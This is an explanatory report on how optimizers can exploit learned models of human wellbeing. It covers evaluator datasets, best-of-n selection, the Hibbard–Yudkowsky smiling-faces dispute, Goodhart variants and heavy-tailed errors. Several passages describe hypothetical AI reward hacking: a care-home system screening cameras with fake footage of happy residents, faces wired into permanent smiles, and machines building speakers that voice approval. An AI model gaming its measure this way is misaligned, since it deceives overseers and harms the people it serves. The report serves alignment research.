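# Adversarial optimization against learned models of human wellbeing

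## Learned models of wellbeing and what it means to optimize against them

A learned model of wellbeing, or *evaluator*, is a computer program that estimates how well people are doing, after training on examples that people have judged. It takes in a description, video or other record of a situation and returns a number, called its *score*. The score is an estimate of *true wellbeing*, which is how well the people in that situation are actually doing, by whatever account of a good life is correct. A good evaluator's scores are close to true wellbeing, at least in the situations where someone has checked.

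People can use an evaluator to compare situations that already exist (measurement) or to choose which situations to bring about (steering). An *optimizer* is any process that selects actions or outcomes because they score highly. It might be a small program that drafts ten replies and sends the top-scoring one, or a future system that plans over years and changes much of the world in the process. If the evaluator overrates some situations, an optimizer will tend to select them, a problem that measurement does not raise. Researchers disagree about whether a powerful optimizer would end up in states that score highly but are not good for the people in them, and much of the disagreement depends on how evaluators work.

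### What the score is a sign of

Philosophers have not settled what wellbeing is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the standard division into three kinds of theory. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when people get what they want, though they differ on whether to count present desires, desires about a whole life, or only the desires a fully informed person would have. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person in a way that can't be reduced to pleasure or satisfied desire. Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine shows how these views differ. The machine can give its users any experience without their knowing they are on a machine. A hedonist has to admit that life inside could go very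 well, but a desire theorist can object that a user who wanted to write a great novel only seems to be writing one. No evaluator observes pleasure, desire or friendship directly, so its builders train it on some measurable sign of one of these: how pleasant people say a scene is, which option they choose, or how a case rates on a list of named goods.

### Training on comparisons

A model of wellbeing can be trained on people's ratings of situations, say from 1 to 10, or on their comparisons between situations. Two early projects used comparisons, which suited the purpose because a coarse rating scale has trouble separating scenarios of similar quality. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 short examples on moral topics, one part of which is used to train a model of pleasantness. Workers wrote pairs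 of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant each would be for the person in it, taking the viewpoint of a typical American. In one pair, somebody bites into something that looked sweet, which is a sour apple in one scenario and a laundry detergent pod in the other. Other workers then ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers threw out the sets that drew substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000 pairs.

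The training itself is simple. The model, written U, reads one scenario and returns one number. For each pair in which people preferred scenario s₁ to scenario s₂, the training procedure computes a penalty:

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ maps any difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the model's probability that people prefer s₁. The penalty is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if s₁ correctly scores two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average penalty.

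The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and the scale has no natural zero to separate a life worth living from one that is not. The formula also constrains the scores only through the pairs that people labelled. For a situation unlike any of those, the score depends on whatever pattern the network happened to learn.

The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained ordered 81.9% of test pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. On a harder test set, filtered to remove superficial cues, it ordered 67.4% correctly. They also printed individual scores from a slightly weaker model, which ordered 79.5% of the ordinary test pairs correctly. These scores are more instructive than the averages. "My cup is half full" scored 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" scored −1.7. Winning $100,000 scored 15.2, winning $101,000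 scored 14.9, and winning $101,101 scored 11.5. The death of everyone on Earth scored higher than getting into a severe car accident.

Two years later, *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applied the same penalty to video. Its dataset, Video to Valence, holds 26,670 silent clips averaging about 14 seconds. (Valence is the psychologist's word for how positive or negative a feeling is.) Annotators watched two clips and marked which was more pleasant. The best model, which had first learned to recognize human actions in a separate video collection, ordered 86.7% of pairs correctly. Without that earlier training, the same design reached 63.4%, so most of the model's improvement over guessing came from learning to recognize what people in videos are doing.

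The dataset includes only pairs on which at least eight of nine annotators agreed. The model was therefore trained and tested on clear cases, and its 86.7% accuracy doesn't measure how well it handles comparisons that divide people. Accuracy was also lower when the model had to put a whole list of three or four clips in the right order. The best result was 44.6%, compared with 17% for guessing. The comparisons inside those lists must have been harder than the rest. A list of four contains three comparisons between neighbouring clips, and if the model got each wrong 13.3% of the time, at most 40% of lists would contain a mistake, whereas more than 55% actually did. The 86.7% also concerns only how viewers feel, and a clip can be pleasant to watch whether or not the people in it are doing well.

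Mazeika and colleagues also tested how well a single emotion predicts which clips people find more pleasant. They had asked viewers to pick the feelings each clip evoked from a list of 27, for a larger set of clips that includes all those in Video to Valence. A simple statistical model that used only the "joy" label predicted the pleasantness rankings 51% of the time, barely better than chance. With all 27 emotions, it reached 89.6%. Both figures are based on emotions that people reported, so the 89.6% doesn't measure how well a machine can interpret video. Joy probably did poorly partly because the researchers deliberately chose pairs of clips that evoked similar emotions. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat one conspicuous sign of happiness as a measure of happiness as a whole.

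### Wellbeing scores in 2025 and 2026

The newer evaluators are mostly general-purpose language models that are given instructions instead of being trained for the task. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four such models survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction. The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary linear regression. The models gave too much weight to education and too little to income and people's sense of freedom. They also understated the differences between countries. Country effects ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 in the survey, but were mostly within half a point of zero in the models' predictions. These were small models even for 2025, and current ones may well do better.

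All the methods, including regression, did worst on the least satisfied people, and errors rose again among the most satisfied. This is partly because guessing near the middle of the scale keeps the average error low. But an optimizer pushes toward the top of the scale, which is one of the two ranges where these predictions were least accurate.

A second group of evaluators grades chatbots on whether their answers are good for the user. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,229 questions covering seven dimensions, including close relationships, health, meaning and faith. This approach resembles an objective list. Language models instructed to act as experts in each dimension grade the free-text answers. A geometric mean combines the scores, so a strong dimension cannot fully make up for a weak one. For example,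 a chatbot with 90 points on six dimensions and 10 on the seventh would have an ordinary average of about 79 but a geometric mean of about 66. The best of 28 chatbots scored 72 out of 100.

*Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports on HumaneBench, whose makers found that most chatbots behave safely by default but that users can easily steer them into manipulative or harmful replies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test of mental health conversations that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop. ImpactBench is broader, and launched in October 2026 according to *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, describes its 809 metrics, each a behaviour that experts or earlier research had marked as helpful or harmful to people.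 A language model checked for these behaviours in 48,540 simulated conversations with ten chatbots. The chatbots showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. When human experts reviewed some of the grades, their majority judgement matched the model's 83.3% of the time.

All of these benchmarks grade what a chatbot wrote, often to a simulated user, and none follows a person's life afterwards. Their makers present them as measurement tools, but measures of wellbeing could easily become training targets, and some researchers want chatbots to be trained for wellbeing. Developers already train chatbots on human comparisons, in which raters choose between candidate replies and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) objects that this rewards what pleases a user in the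 moment. It calls on providers to offer a mode optimized for long-term wellbeing, with training signals such as reduced regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. It concedes that such outcomes arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, which is why training falls back on quicker substitutes. An evaluator that predicts the later outcomes from the conversation alone would be a tempting substitute.

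### Searching for a high score

How much an optimizer can exploit an evaluator's errors depends on how hard it searches. Measuring this requires a *baseline distribution*, which is the range of outcomes, with their frequencies, that would occur if nothing selected for the score. For a chatbot, it is the spread of replies the system would give without that selection. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly selection favours high scores relative to this baseline.

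The simplest way to apply pressure is *best-of-n*, which draws n candidates from the baseline and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1 there is no selection, and as n grows the results move further from what the baseline ordinarily produces. *KL divergence* is the usual measure of this shift. If p(y) is the probability of an outcome y under the baseline and q(y) is its probability after selection, the KL divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over outcomes drawn from q. It is zero when selection changes nothing, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

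Suppose the baseline produces a good or a bad outcome with equal probability, and the evaluator scores the good one higher. Best-of-2 fails only if both draws are bad, so the probability of the good outcome rises to 3/4. The KL divergence from the baseline is 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13 nats. It stays below log 2, about 0.69 nats, for any n, because selection can at most raise the probability of the good outcome from 1/2 to 1.

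For richer baselines, researchers commonly calculate the KL divergence between best-of-n and the baseline as log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which earlier work had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when each outcome is so rare that the n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat, as with long passages of text. In that case, best-of-10 gives a divergence of 1.4 nats, best-of-1000 about 5.9, and best-of-1,000,000 about 12.8, so a few extra nats can reflect a much larger search.

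Training can also apply pressure. A common method rewards a high score and subtracts a penalty, β, for each nat of divergence from the baseline. The exact solution, as Beirami and colleagues note, multiplies each outcome's baseline probability by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, if one outcome scores five points above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 148. Under either method, an outcome that the baseline could never produce keeps a probability of zero. A system that designs outcomes from scratch isn't limited to what the baseline could produce.

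The standard example of what a search can find comes from image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that a classifier labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They calculated whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the classifier towards error, then shifted every pixel a tiny amount in that direction. The photograph looked the same to a human, but the classifier now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. An *adversarial example* is an input constructed or selected to make a model err in this way. The counterpart for a wellbeing evaluator is an *adversarial state*, a state of the world that scores highly because of an error that the search has found. Nobody involved needs to be hostile, since the search only has to favour high scores. If it finds enough such errors, it may reach *overoptimization*,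 the stage at which raising the score further lowers true quality.

Ordinary accuracy tests are poorly suited to catching errors that a search would exploit. Imagine an evaluator that judges 999 situations in 1,000 perfectly and scores the remaining one above all the others. A test on a random sample would find it about 99.9% accurate. But picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 random situations would return an overrated one about 63% of the time, and picking from 10,000 would do so almost every time. Whether real evaluators have errors like this is an empirical question. The published figures for ETHICS, Video to Valence and ImpactBench all measure accuracy on ordinary cases, which is a separate property from reliability under search.

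## The smiling-faces argument and four ways a high score can mislead

The worry that a search would exploit a learned measure of happiness is older than any of the evaluators described above. It developed between 2001 and 2008 in a dispute between Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The dispute is known for its central image, a galaxy filled with tiny smiling faces. Yudkowsky made two arguments, and Hibbard's main reply addresses only one of them.

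### What Hibbard proposed

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) sought an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. He argued that laws are always ambiguous and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them, so he preferred to give machines the right motives. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire the result into more powerful machines as a fixed source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. In this report's terms, the recognizer is an evaluator and the powerful machine is an optimizer.

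The same article also asked for machines that predict people's future happiness and measures of their quality of life, such as health and wealth, and that treat those predictions as values too. It warned against reducing everything to one number, such as average happiness, because that could reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. Hibbard's model for such a machine was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it. A year later, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002) added that the machine should use a simulator to balance immediate gratification against long-term happiness, much as people do for themselves.

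These additions would prevent some bad outcomes. For example, considering long-term happiness counts against handing out a drug that brings a week of bliss and ten years of addiction. But if the machine learns about happiness only through the recognizer, its forecast of long-term happiness is a forecast of the recognizer's future output, so any error in the recognizer carries over to the forecast. Valuing each person separately has a similar limit, since it changes only how the scores are combined. Health and wealth would provide some independent evidence, though the machine has to estimate those as well.

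### The exchange

In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), a message to a mailing list, Hibbard quoted and answered an early version of Yudkowsky's objection. Yudkowsky had written that "euphoride", evidently a drug, would satisfy a measure based on faces, voices and body language, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard replied that only an unintelligent system, reacting by reflex, would settle for such things. He compared an intelligent machine to a baby, which loves its mother for her warmth, milk and smiles, then develops a rich set of values about her as its mind grows. In the same way, he argued, the machine would come to connect human happiness with family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He added that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never been tempted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

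In a message earlier that month, Hibbard had described simple measures of happiness as starting values that learning would elaborate. This does seem to happen in people, but whether it would happen in his machine depends on its design, because a machine can learn much more about the world while its reward still comes from the same recognizer.

The smiley-face example dates from 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal. Yudkowsky asked whether a trained network would class a tiny picture of a smiley face with a smiling human, and whether a superintelligence built on that network would tile the galaxy with such pictures. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than people, which "will certainly not be fooled". In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), published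 on his website, he added that the scenario contradicts itself, because it supposes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. Others have found this argument persuasive. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* presents it as the view most lay readers would take, and Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also cites it with approval, while granting that machines do exploit badly specified rewards.

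Yudkowsky (2006) replied in *Re: Two draft papers* that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. A superintelligence could certainly distinguish a molecular smiley from a human smile, just as it could distinguish two photographs of the same person. It would still need a rule for which things count as happy, and it couldn't get that rule just by examining them. Yudkowsky had put the point in an earlier message as "The AI *is* the code". Nobody inside the machine reads its reward system, notices that the programmers meant something else, and rejects it.

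Hibbard answered that people agree very widely about classifications, which is how they understand one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them, and that people clearly agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human.

*Magical Categories* (2008) is the fullest statement of Yudkowsky's side. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. With only three pixels, there are 8 possible images and 2^8 = 256 ways to sort them. After someone has labelled five of the images, 2^3 = 8 ways of sorting the other three remain, all consistent with the labels. The learner's choice among these eight depends on its built-in tendency to favor some patterns over others. Yudkowsky illustrated this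 with a story, which he could never trace to a source, about an army network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks. It had learned to detect clouds, because the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and those without came from sunny days.

He also argued that people revise their concepts when a new kind of case forces them to. His example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine how to judge her case, because nobody in ancient Greece had faced one like it.

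In the essay's second argument, the machine learns exactly what people mean by a smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it is powerful, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile", and make copies. The recognizer makes no mistake here, so a more accurate one would not help.

The counting argument proves that examples alone cannot determine a concept's boundary. It doesn't show that a real learner is likely to choose a bad one, since the same count applies to every concept that people and machines have learned successfully. Hibbard's appeal to human consensus also looks stronger now than it did in 2006. Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values implicitly from their training text, and a current model could easily explain why a molecular smiley is not a happy person.

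However, it matters which part of the system has that knowledge. Under the 2001 plan, engineers would train a relatively simple recognizer and then fix it in place. A cleverer machine built around it could understand that molecular smileys are not happy people and still be rewarded for them, because the recognizer scores them highly. The contradiction Hibbard saw disappears if an intelligent planner is rewarded by a mistaken recognizer. His 2006 defence assumes a different design, with a recognizer better than any human. Hibbard explicitly repudiated the hard-wired version and pointed to a 2004 paper in which the machine keeps relearning how to recognize happiness, guided by people's agreement. Yudkowsky thought the change made no relevant difference, because the machine could then manufacture tiny speakers that voice agreement.

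### The argument in five premises

The general argument does not depend on smiles. Neither man set it out in this form, but it needs five premises:

1. The system selects strongly for a high score.
2. The evaluator overrates some states of the world, scoring them above every state that is really good.
3. The system can bring about some of those overrated states.
4. The evaluator does not improve as fast as the search does.
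5. Nothing keeps the search among states where the evaluator is accurate.

If all five hold, the system will tend to reach a state that scores highly but is not good for the people in it. A critic needs to refute only one of them, though what follows depends on which one.

Weak selection rarely returns an overrated state. With the evaluator imagined earlier, which badly overrates one situation in 1,000, picking the best of ten situations returns an overrated one about 1% of the time. Picking the best of 10,000 nearly always does, even though it examines almost none of the possibilities. Heylighen doubts that a system could maximize any realistic measure of value, because there are too many possible outcomes for a physical computer to evaluate. That is a good reason to think no system will find the true maximum, but a search can exploit the evaluator's errors without finding it. Selection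 might also be weak because capable systems don't maximize scores at all, which is the issue in a later dispute about computer-generated faces.

Hibbard's claim that a good recognizer would not be fooled amounts to denying that the evaluator overrates anything by much. Suppose the score is within ε of true wellbeing for every state the system can reach, and the system picks the state with the highest score. The true wellbeing of the chosen state is at most ε below its score. That score is at least as high as the score of the truly best state, which is at most ε below the best state's true wellbeing. The chosen state is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. If the largest error is half a point on a ten-point scale, maximizing the score leaves people at most one point below the best achievable wellbeing. This is reassuring if the evaluator's errors are small everywhere, but the guarantee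 depends on the largest error, and an accuracy test on ordinary cases measures the average. Underrating states is less dangerous than overrating them. An evaluator that only underrated states would make the system miss some good ones, but no state would turn out worse than its score.

The system may be unable to reach the overrated states. For example, a pattern of pixels might score very highly even though no arrangement of people and objects would produce it on a camera. That error is harmless as long as the system can act only on the people and objects, not on the pixels. But a system can reach more states as its abilities grow. Yudkowsky expected a machine rewarded for smiles to appear to work correctly while it was weak and to go wrong once it became superintelligent, so a good early record would be weak evidence of how it would behave later.

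Developers might also correct the evaluator faster than the system finds its errors. Each error they discover can become a training example, and the system then has to find another. Hibbard's relearning scheme was an attempt at this. But a correction helps only if it comes before the system does something people can't undo. Yudkowsky imagined it coming too late, with programmers frowning frantically at a machine that had already made so many molecular faces that the frowns made no difference.

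Finally, developers might confine the search to familiar states, for instance with a conservative concept boundary, a simple rule that covers the known good examples and admits little else. The system would then not choose overrated states, even if they existed and were attainable. It would also miss any good states outside the boundary.

### Where the error sits

A score can exceed true wellbeing for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Let x be the actual state of the world, and let o be the record of it that reaches the evaluator, such as a video. Write S(o) for the score and W(x) for true wellbeing. Two more quantities are useful. J(o) is the judgement that the people who labelled the training examples would make from the record, and J(x) is the judgement they would make if they knew the whole situation. With everything on the same scale,

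S(o) − W(x) = [S(o) − J(o)] + [J(o) − J(x)] + [J(x) − W(x)]

This holds for any values because the terms in J cancel. The three brackets are the model's departure from its labellers' judgement, the effect of a misleading record, and the gap between the labellers' standard and real wellbeing.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies such failures differently. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The paper names four ways in which optimizing a measure can break its link to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These categories describe how the link breaks, while the equation shows where the error is, so the two schemes overlap but don't match exactly.

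**An accidental error found by search.** Suppose a person's wellbeing is 2h − 0.2h², where h is hours of company per day, and nobody in the training examples has more than two hours. A straight line, 1.6h, fits all those examples to within 0.2 points. At twelve hours, the line predicts 19.2, while true wellbeing is −4.8. An optimizer using the line would keep people in company all day, although five hours would be best for them. The labellers would have seen the problem at once if they had been shown such a case.

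Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart and distinguish two versions. In the first, which applies here, the model is a simplification that works only in the region it came from. In the second, the relationship itself changes at some point, as it might when people no longer have anywhere to be alone. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation (estimating values within the range of the data) and extrapolation (estimating values beyond it). The altered panda photograph fits the category less neatly because the picture itself was not extreme.

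**A faithful model of the wrong concept.** An evaluator may reproduce its labellers' judgements perfectly when those judgements are about something other than wellbeing. Yudkowsky's wired faces are one example. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) quotes another from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a system with the goal "make us smile" paralyses people's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. The paper notes that a broader target, such as the PERMA list from psychology (positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment), would block several of Bostrom's examples, but not necessarily all of them.

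To tell a wrong concept from an accidental error, one can imagine showing the labellers the whole situation and asking them the original question again. If they reject the state, the evaluator has made an accidental error by their own standard, and more examples of the right kind should help. If they say those are smiles, the concept is wrong, and more examples will only teach it to the evaluator more exactly, so the remedy is to ask people a different question. The recognizer Hibbard promised, one more accurate than people, would address the problem of molecular smileys but not that of wired faces.

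**A corrupted observation.** A care home uses cameras and an evaluator to track how its residents are doing. The system that runs the home puts a screen in front of each camera and plays footage of residents laughing over dinner. The evaluator scores the footage as its labellers would, and they were asking the right question, but the footage doesn't show what is happening in the home.

Both wired faces and false footage are examples of what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart. In ordinary life, happiness causes smiles, smiles cause certain images to reach the camera, and those images cause high scores. An optimizer can intervene at any link. If it produces the smiles directly or replaces the images, every later link still works and the score rises, but the score no longer depends on happiness. It could also overwrite the score. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this kind of failure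 doesn't require ignorance. The designers may understand perfectly how smiles relate to happiness, but the optimizer's action breaks that relationship.

**The ordinary overestimate.** Suppose an evaluator rates 1,000 care homes. True quality is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same average and standard deviation. On average, the top-scoring home will score about 4.6 but have a true quality of about 2.3. Half of its apparent advantage is luck, because a home is more likely to come first if its error is favourable. This is regressional Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.

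This form of error is also mild. A home at 2.3 is better than about 99% of the others, so choosing by score was a good idea even though the score was too optimistic. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat, since statistics provides the correction. Here, the correction is to halve every score, which makes the expectation more accurate but doesn't change which home ranks first. The choice changes only if some scores are noisier than others, for example because some homes have fewer observations. The error's being mild also depends on the errors in the scores roughly following a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when very large errors are common enough, the highest scores can go with lower true value.

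Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. If the owners of the care homes are paid by score, they may film only the cheerful residents or stop admitting people with depression. Adversarial states have a similar name but require no such opponent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the taxonomy to learned evaluators and reserves the adversarial type for systems that actively manipulate the measure. Such manipulation was not expected in the paper's experiments because the models were not capable enough.

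### Can a standard of value be mistaken?

Dai's *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* suggests that human values may have adversarial examples, as machine-learning systems do, so even an AI that tried to follow people's values might corrupt them by accident. One objection is that this makes no sense, because a classifier errs when it departs from what people mean by "panda", but people's values have nothing to depart from if they are themselves the standard.

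The objection applies to the last bracket in the equation, the gap between the labellers' fully informed judgement and true wellbeing. It doesn't rule out accidental errors or corrupted observations, since an evaluator is only a model of somebody's values and can be wrong about them. Whether the gap can exist depends on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is pleasure, it clearly can, because people can be wrong about how much pleasure a life contains. If wellbeing is the satisfaction of a person's present desires, a person who knows all the facts has much less room to be wrong. Theories that appeal to informed or idealized desires fall in between, because a person's actual verdict can be mistaken, but only compared with the verdict they would reach under better conditions.

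This last possibility explains how people's values could be mistaken by their own standards. People don't trust all their judgements equally. Someone might approve of a way of life late at night after hours of skilful persuasion, then reject it the next morning after learning how the persuasion worked. Most people would say the first judgement was the mistake, and they can say so without believing in an objective list of goods. A system that searches for whatever people will approve of could find many such judgements.

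Very unfamiliar situations raise a different difficulty, because a person's values may not cover them. A sensible person asked to compare two alien ways of living might decline to rank them, but an evaluator of the kind described earlier returns a number for any input. The objector is right that such a number doesn't contradict any human value, but it isn't based on one either, and an optimizer will still act on it if it is high enough.

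Calling a state adversarial therefore assumes that how well people are doing in it is independent of the score. It also requires a view about which judgements have authority, and that view can change the diagnosis. If a system puts everyone into Nozick's experience machine, a hedonist may see nothing wrong, while a desire theorist sees a failure. Molecular smileys are an unusually easy case because they contain no people, and no standard theory of wellbeing counts them as lives going well.

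Choosing whose judgement counts is hardest when the system can change the people who judge. Hibbard (2014) treated this as a central problem in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, and proposed that people alive now should judge every possible future. The system would model each person, let the modelled person explore a simulation of the future, and obtain a value between 0 and 1. It would then average these values, with extra weight on improvements for those who gave low ones. Under this scheme, a future gains nothing from people having become easier to please, because the people in it don't do the judging. But Hibbard also thought it would be a catastrophe for machines to go on serving outdated values, and wanted the system to relearn people's values at regular intervals. Each round of relearning would include any changes the system itself had caused since the last one, even those that people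 would have refused beforehand.

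## What happens to true quality as optimization increases

In the care-home example, where true quality and the evaluator's error were both normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 1,000 homes scored about 4.6 but had a true quality of about 2.3. Searching a million homes would widen the gap but still find a better home, with a score of about 6.9 and a true quality of about 3.4. If all of an evaluator's errors behaved this way, the only harm would be overestimating the quality of the chosen option.

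Real evaluators may not behave like this. Whether they do depends on how common very large errors are, and on whether the errors are worse in some situations than in others.

### When large errors are common

In a normal distribution, large errors quickly become rare. Fewer than 1% of the errors above 4 are also above 5. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed. It looks much like a bell curve near the middle, but more than half of its errors above 4 are also above 5. If the care homes' errors followed this distribution while their true quality stayed normal, searching harder would soon make the result worse.

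| Homes compared | Expected true quality of the winner, normal errors | Expected true quality of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring home out of a million has an average score of about 140 but is barely better than a home picked at random. The heavy tails cause this, rather than the errors' larger standard deviation (1.73 instead of 1). If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, the highest-scoring home would still have an average true quality of about 1.6 when chosen from 1,000 homes and about 2.4 when chosen from a million.

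*When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains the difference by how a very high sum of true value and error is most likely to arise. When both are normally distributed, each extra point of either reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so a very high sum most likely includes some of each. When the error is heavy-tailed, each extra point of error reduces the probability by a smaller factor than the last, so a very high sum most likely comes from a single enormous error.

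Heavy tails can also come from not knowing how noisy each measurement is. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results*, imagines medical trials of treatments whose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The noise varies from trial to trial, mostly between 1 and 3, and nobody knows which trials are noisier. A treatment's expected quality peaks at 0.57, when its measured result is about 2.8, so no result could convince a careful reader that the treatment is in the top quarter. Expected quality falls as results rise further, because a result as high as 10 is mostly evidence that the trial was very noisy.

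There is good evidence that errors like these are common in science. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities to see how far measurements of the same quantity disagreed, relative to their reported uncertainties. In 2% of the comparisons in medicine, the measurements differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty, which would happen less than once in a million comparisons if errors were normal. A Student's t distribution with roughly two or three degrees of freedom fit best in every field. A neural network may err differently from the laboratories and clinical trials Bailey studied, but normal errors look like a poor default assumption.

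*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of the result in the table. It assumes that the score is true value plus an independent error, and that the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of true value. As the score threshold for selection rises, the average true value of what is selected returns to the baseline average. The paper also proves that if the error's tail is thin enough, as with a normal distribution, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of what is selected grows without limit.

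"Catastrophic" here means only that selection doesn't improve true quality. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad. The reply was that this depends on the starting point, since a random choice among everything a superintelligent system could do might be a disaster.

A second theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* concerns KL divergence and doesn't require independence. If scores under the baseline are heavy-tailed, some way of choosing outcomes will make the average score arbitrarily high while keeping the divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Under the Student's t distribution above, a score over a million turns up about once in 10^18 draws. If such scores instead turn up once in 10,000 draws and everything else stays almost the same, the average score rises by about 150, while the divergence is about 0.003 nats, far less than for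 best-of-2. If true value is normal, a divergence that small can improve it by at most 0.08 standard deviations. So a system can stay very close to its baseline by this measure while nearly all of its score comes from error.

The theorem proves that such choices exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two evaluators that developers use to train chatbots. The scores of ordinary machine-written text were roughly normally distributed, though one test on random strings was ambiguous. They then searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would take about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Evaluators of this kind therefore seem to have light tails, at least in the searches done so far.

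If errors do have heavy tails, ordinary standards of accuracy are far too low. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* derives a rough rule for errors with a power-law tail heavier than that of true value. When the score's correlation with true value is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can already be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

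### When the error depends on the situation

Most of these results treat error as noise unrelated to true value. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* found this implausible for an evaluator under strong optimization and gave artificial smiling faces as a counterexample.

Dependence can ruin the result even when every error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator is exactly right about every situation more than one standard deviation from the average, and makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 about the rest. This is more accurate than making the same errors everywhere, but it is worse to optimize. With errors everywhere, expected true value is a fifth of the score, so a score of 10 indicates a true value of 2, and higher scores indicate more. With errors only in the middle, a genuine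 10 is a one-in-10^23 event, whereas an error of 9 or more on a mediocre situation happens about once in 300,000 cases. Practically everything that scores above 10 is therefore mediocre, and its expected true value can't rise above 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because the mediocre situations most likely to reach a high score are the best of them. Their point survives.)

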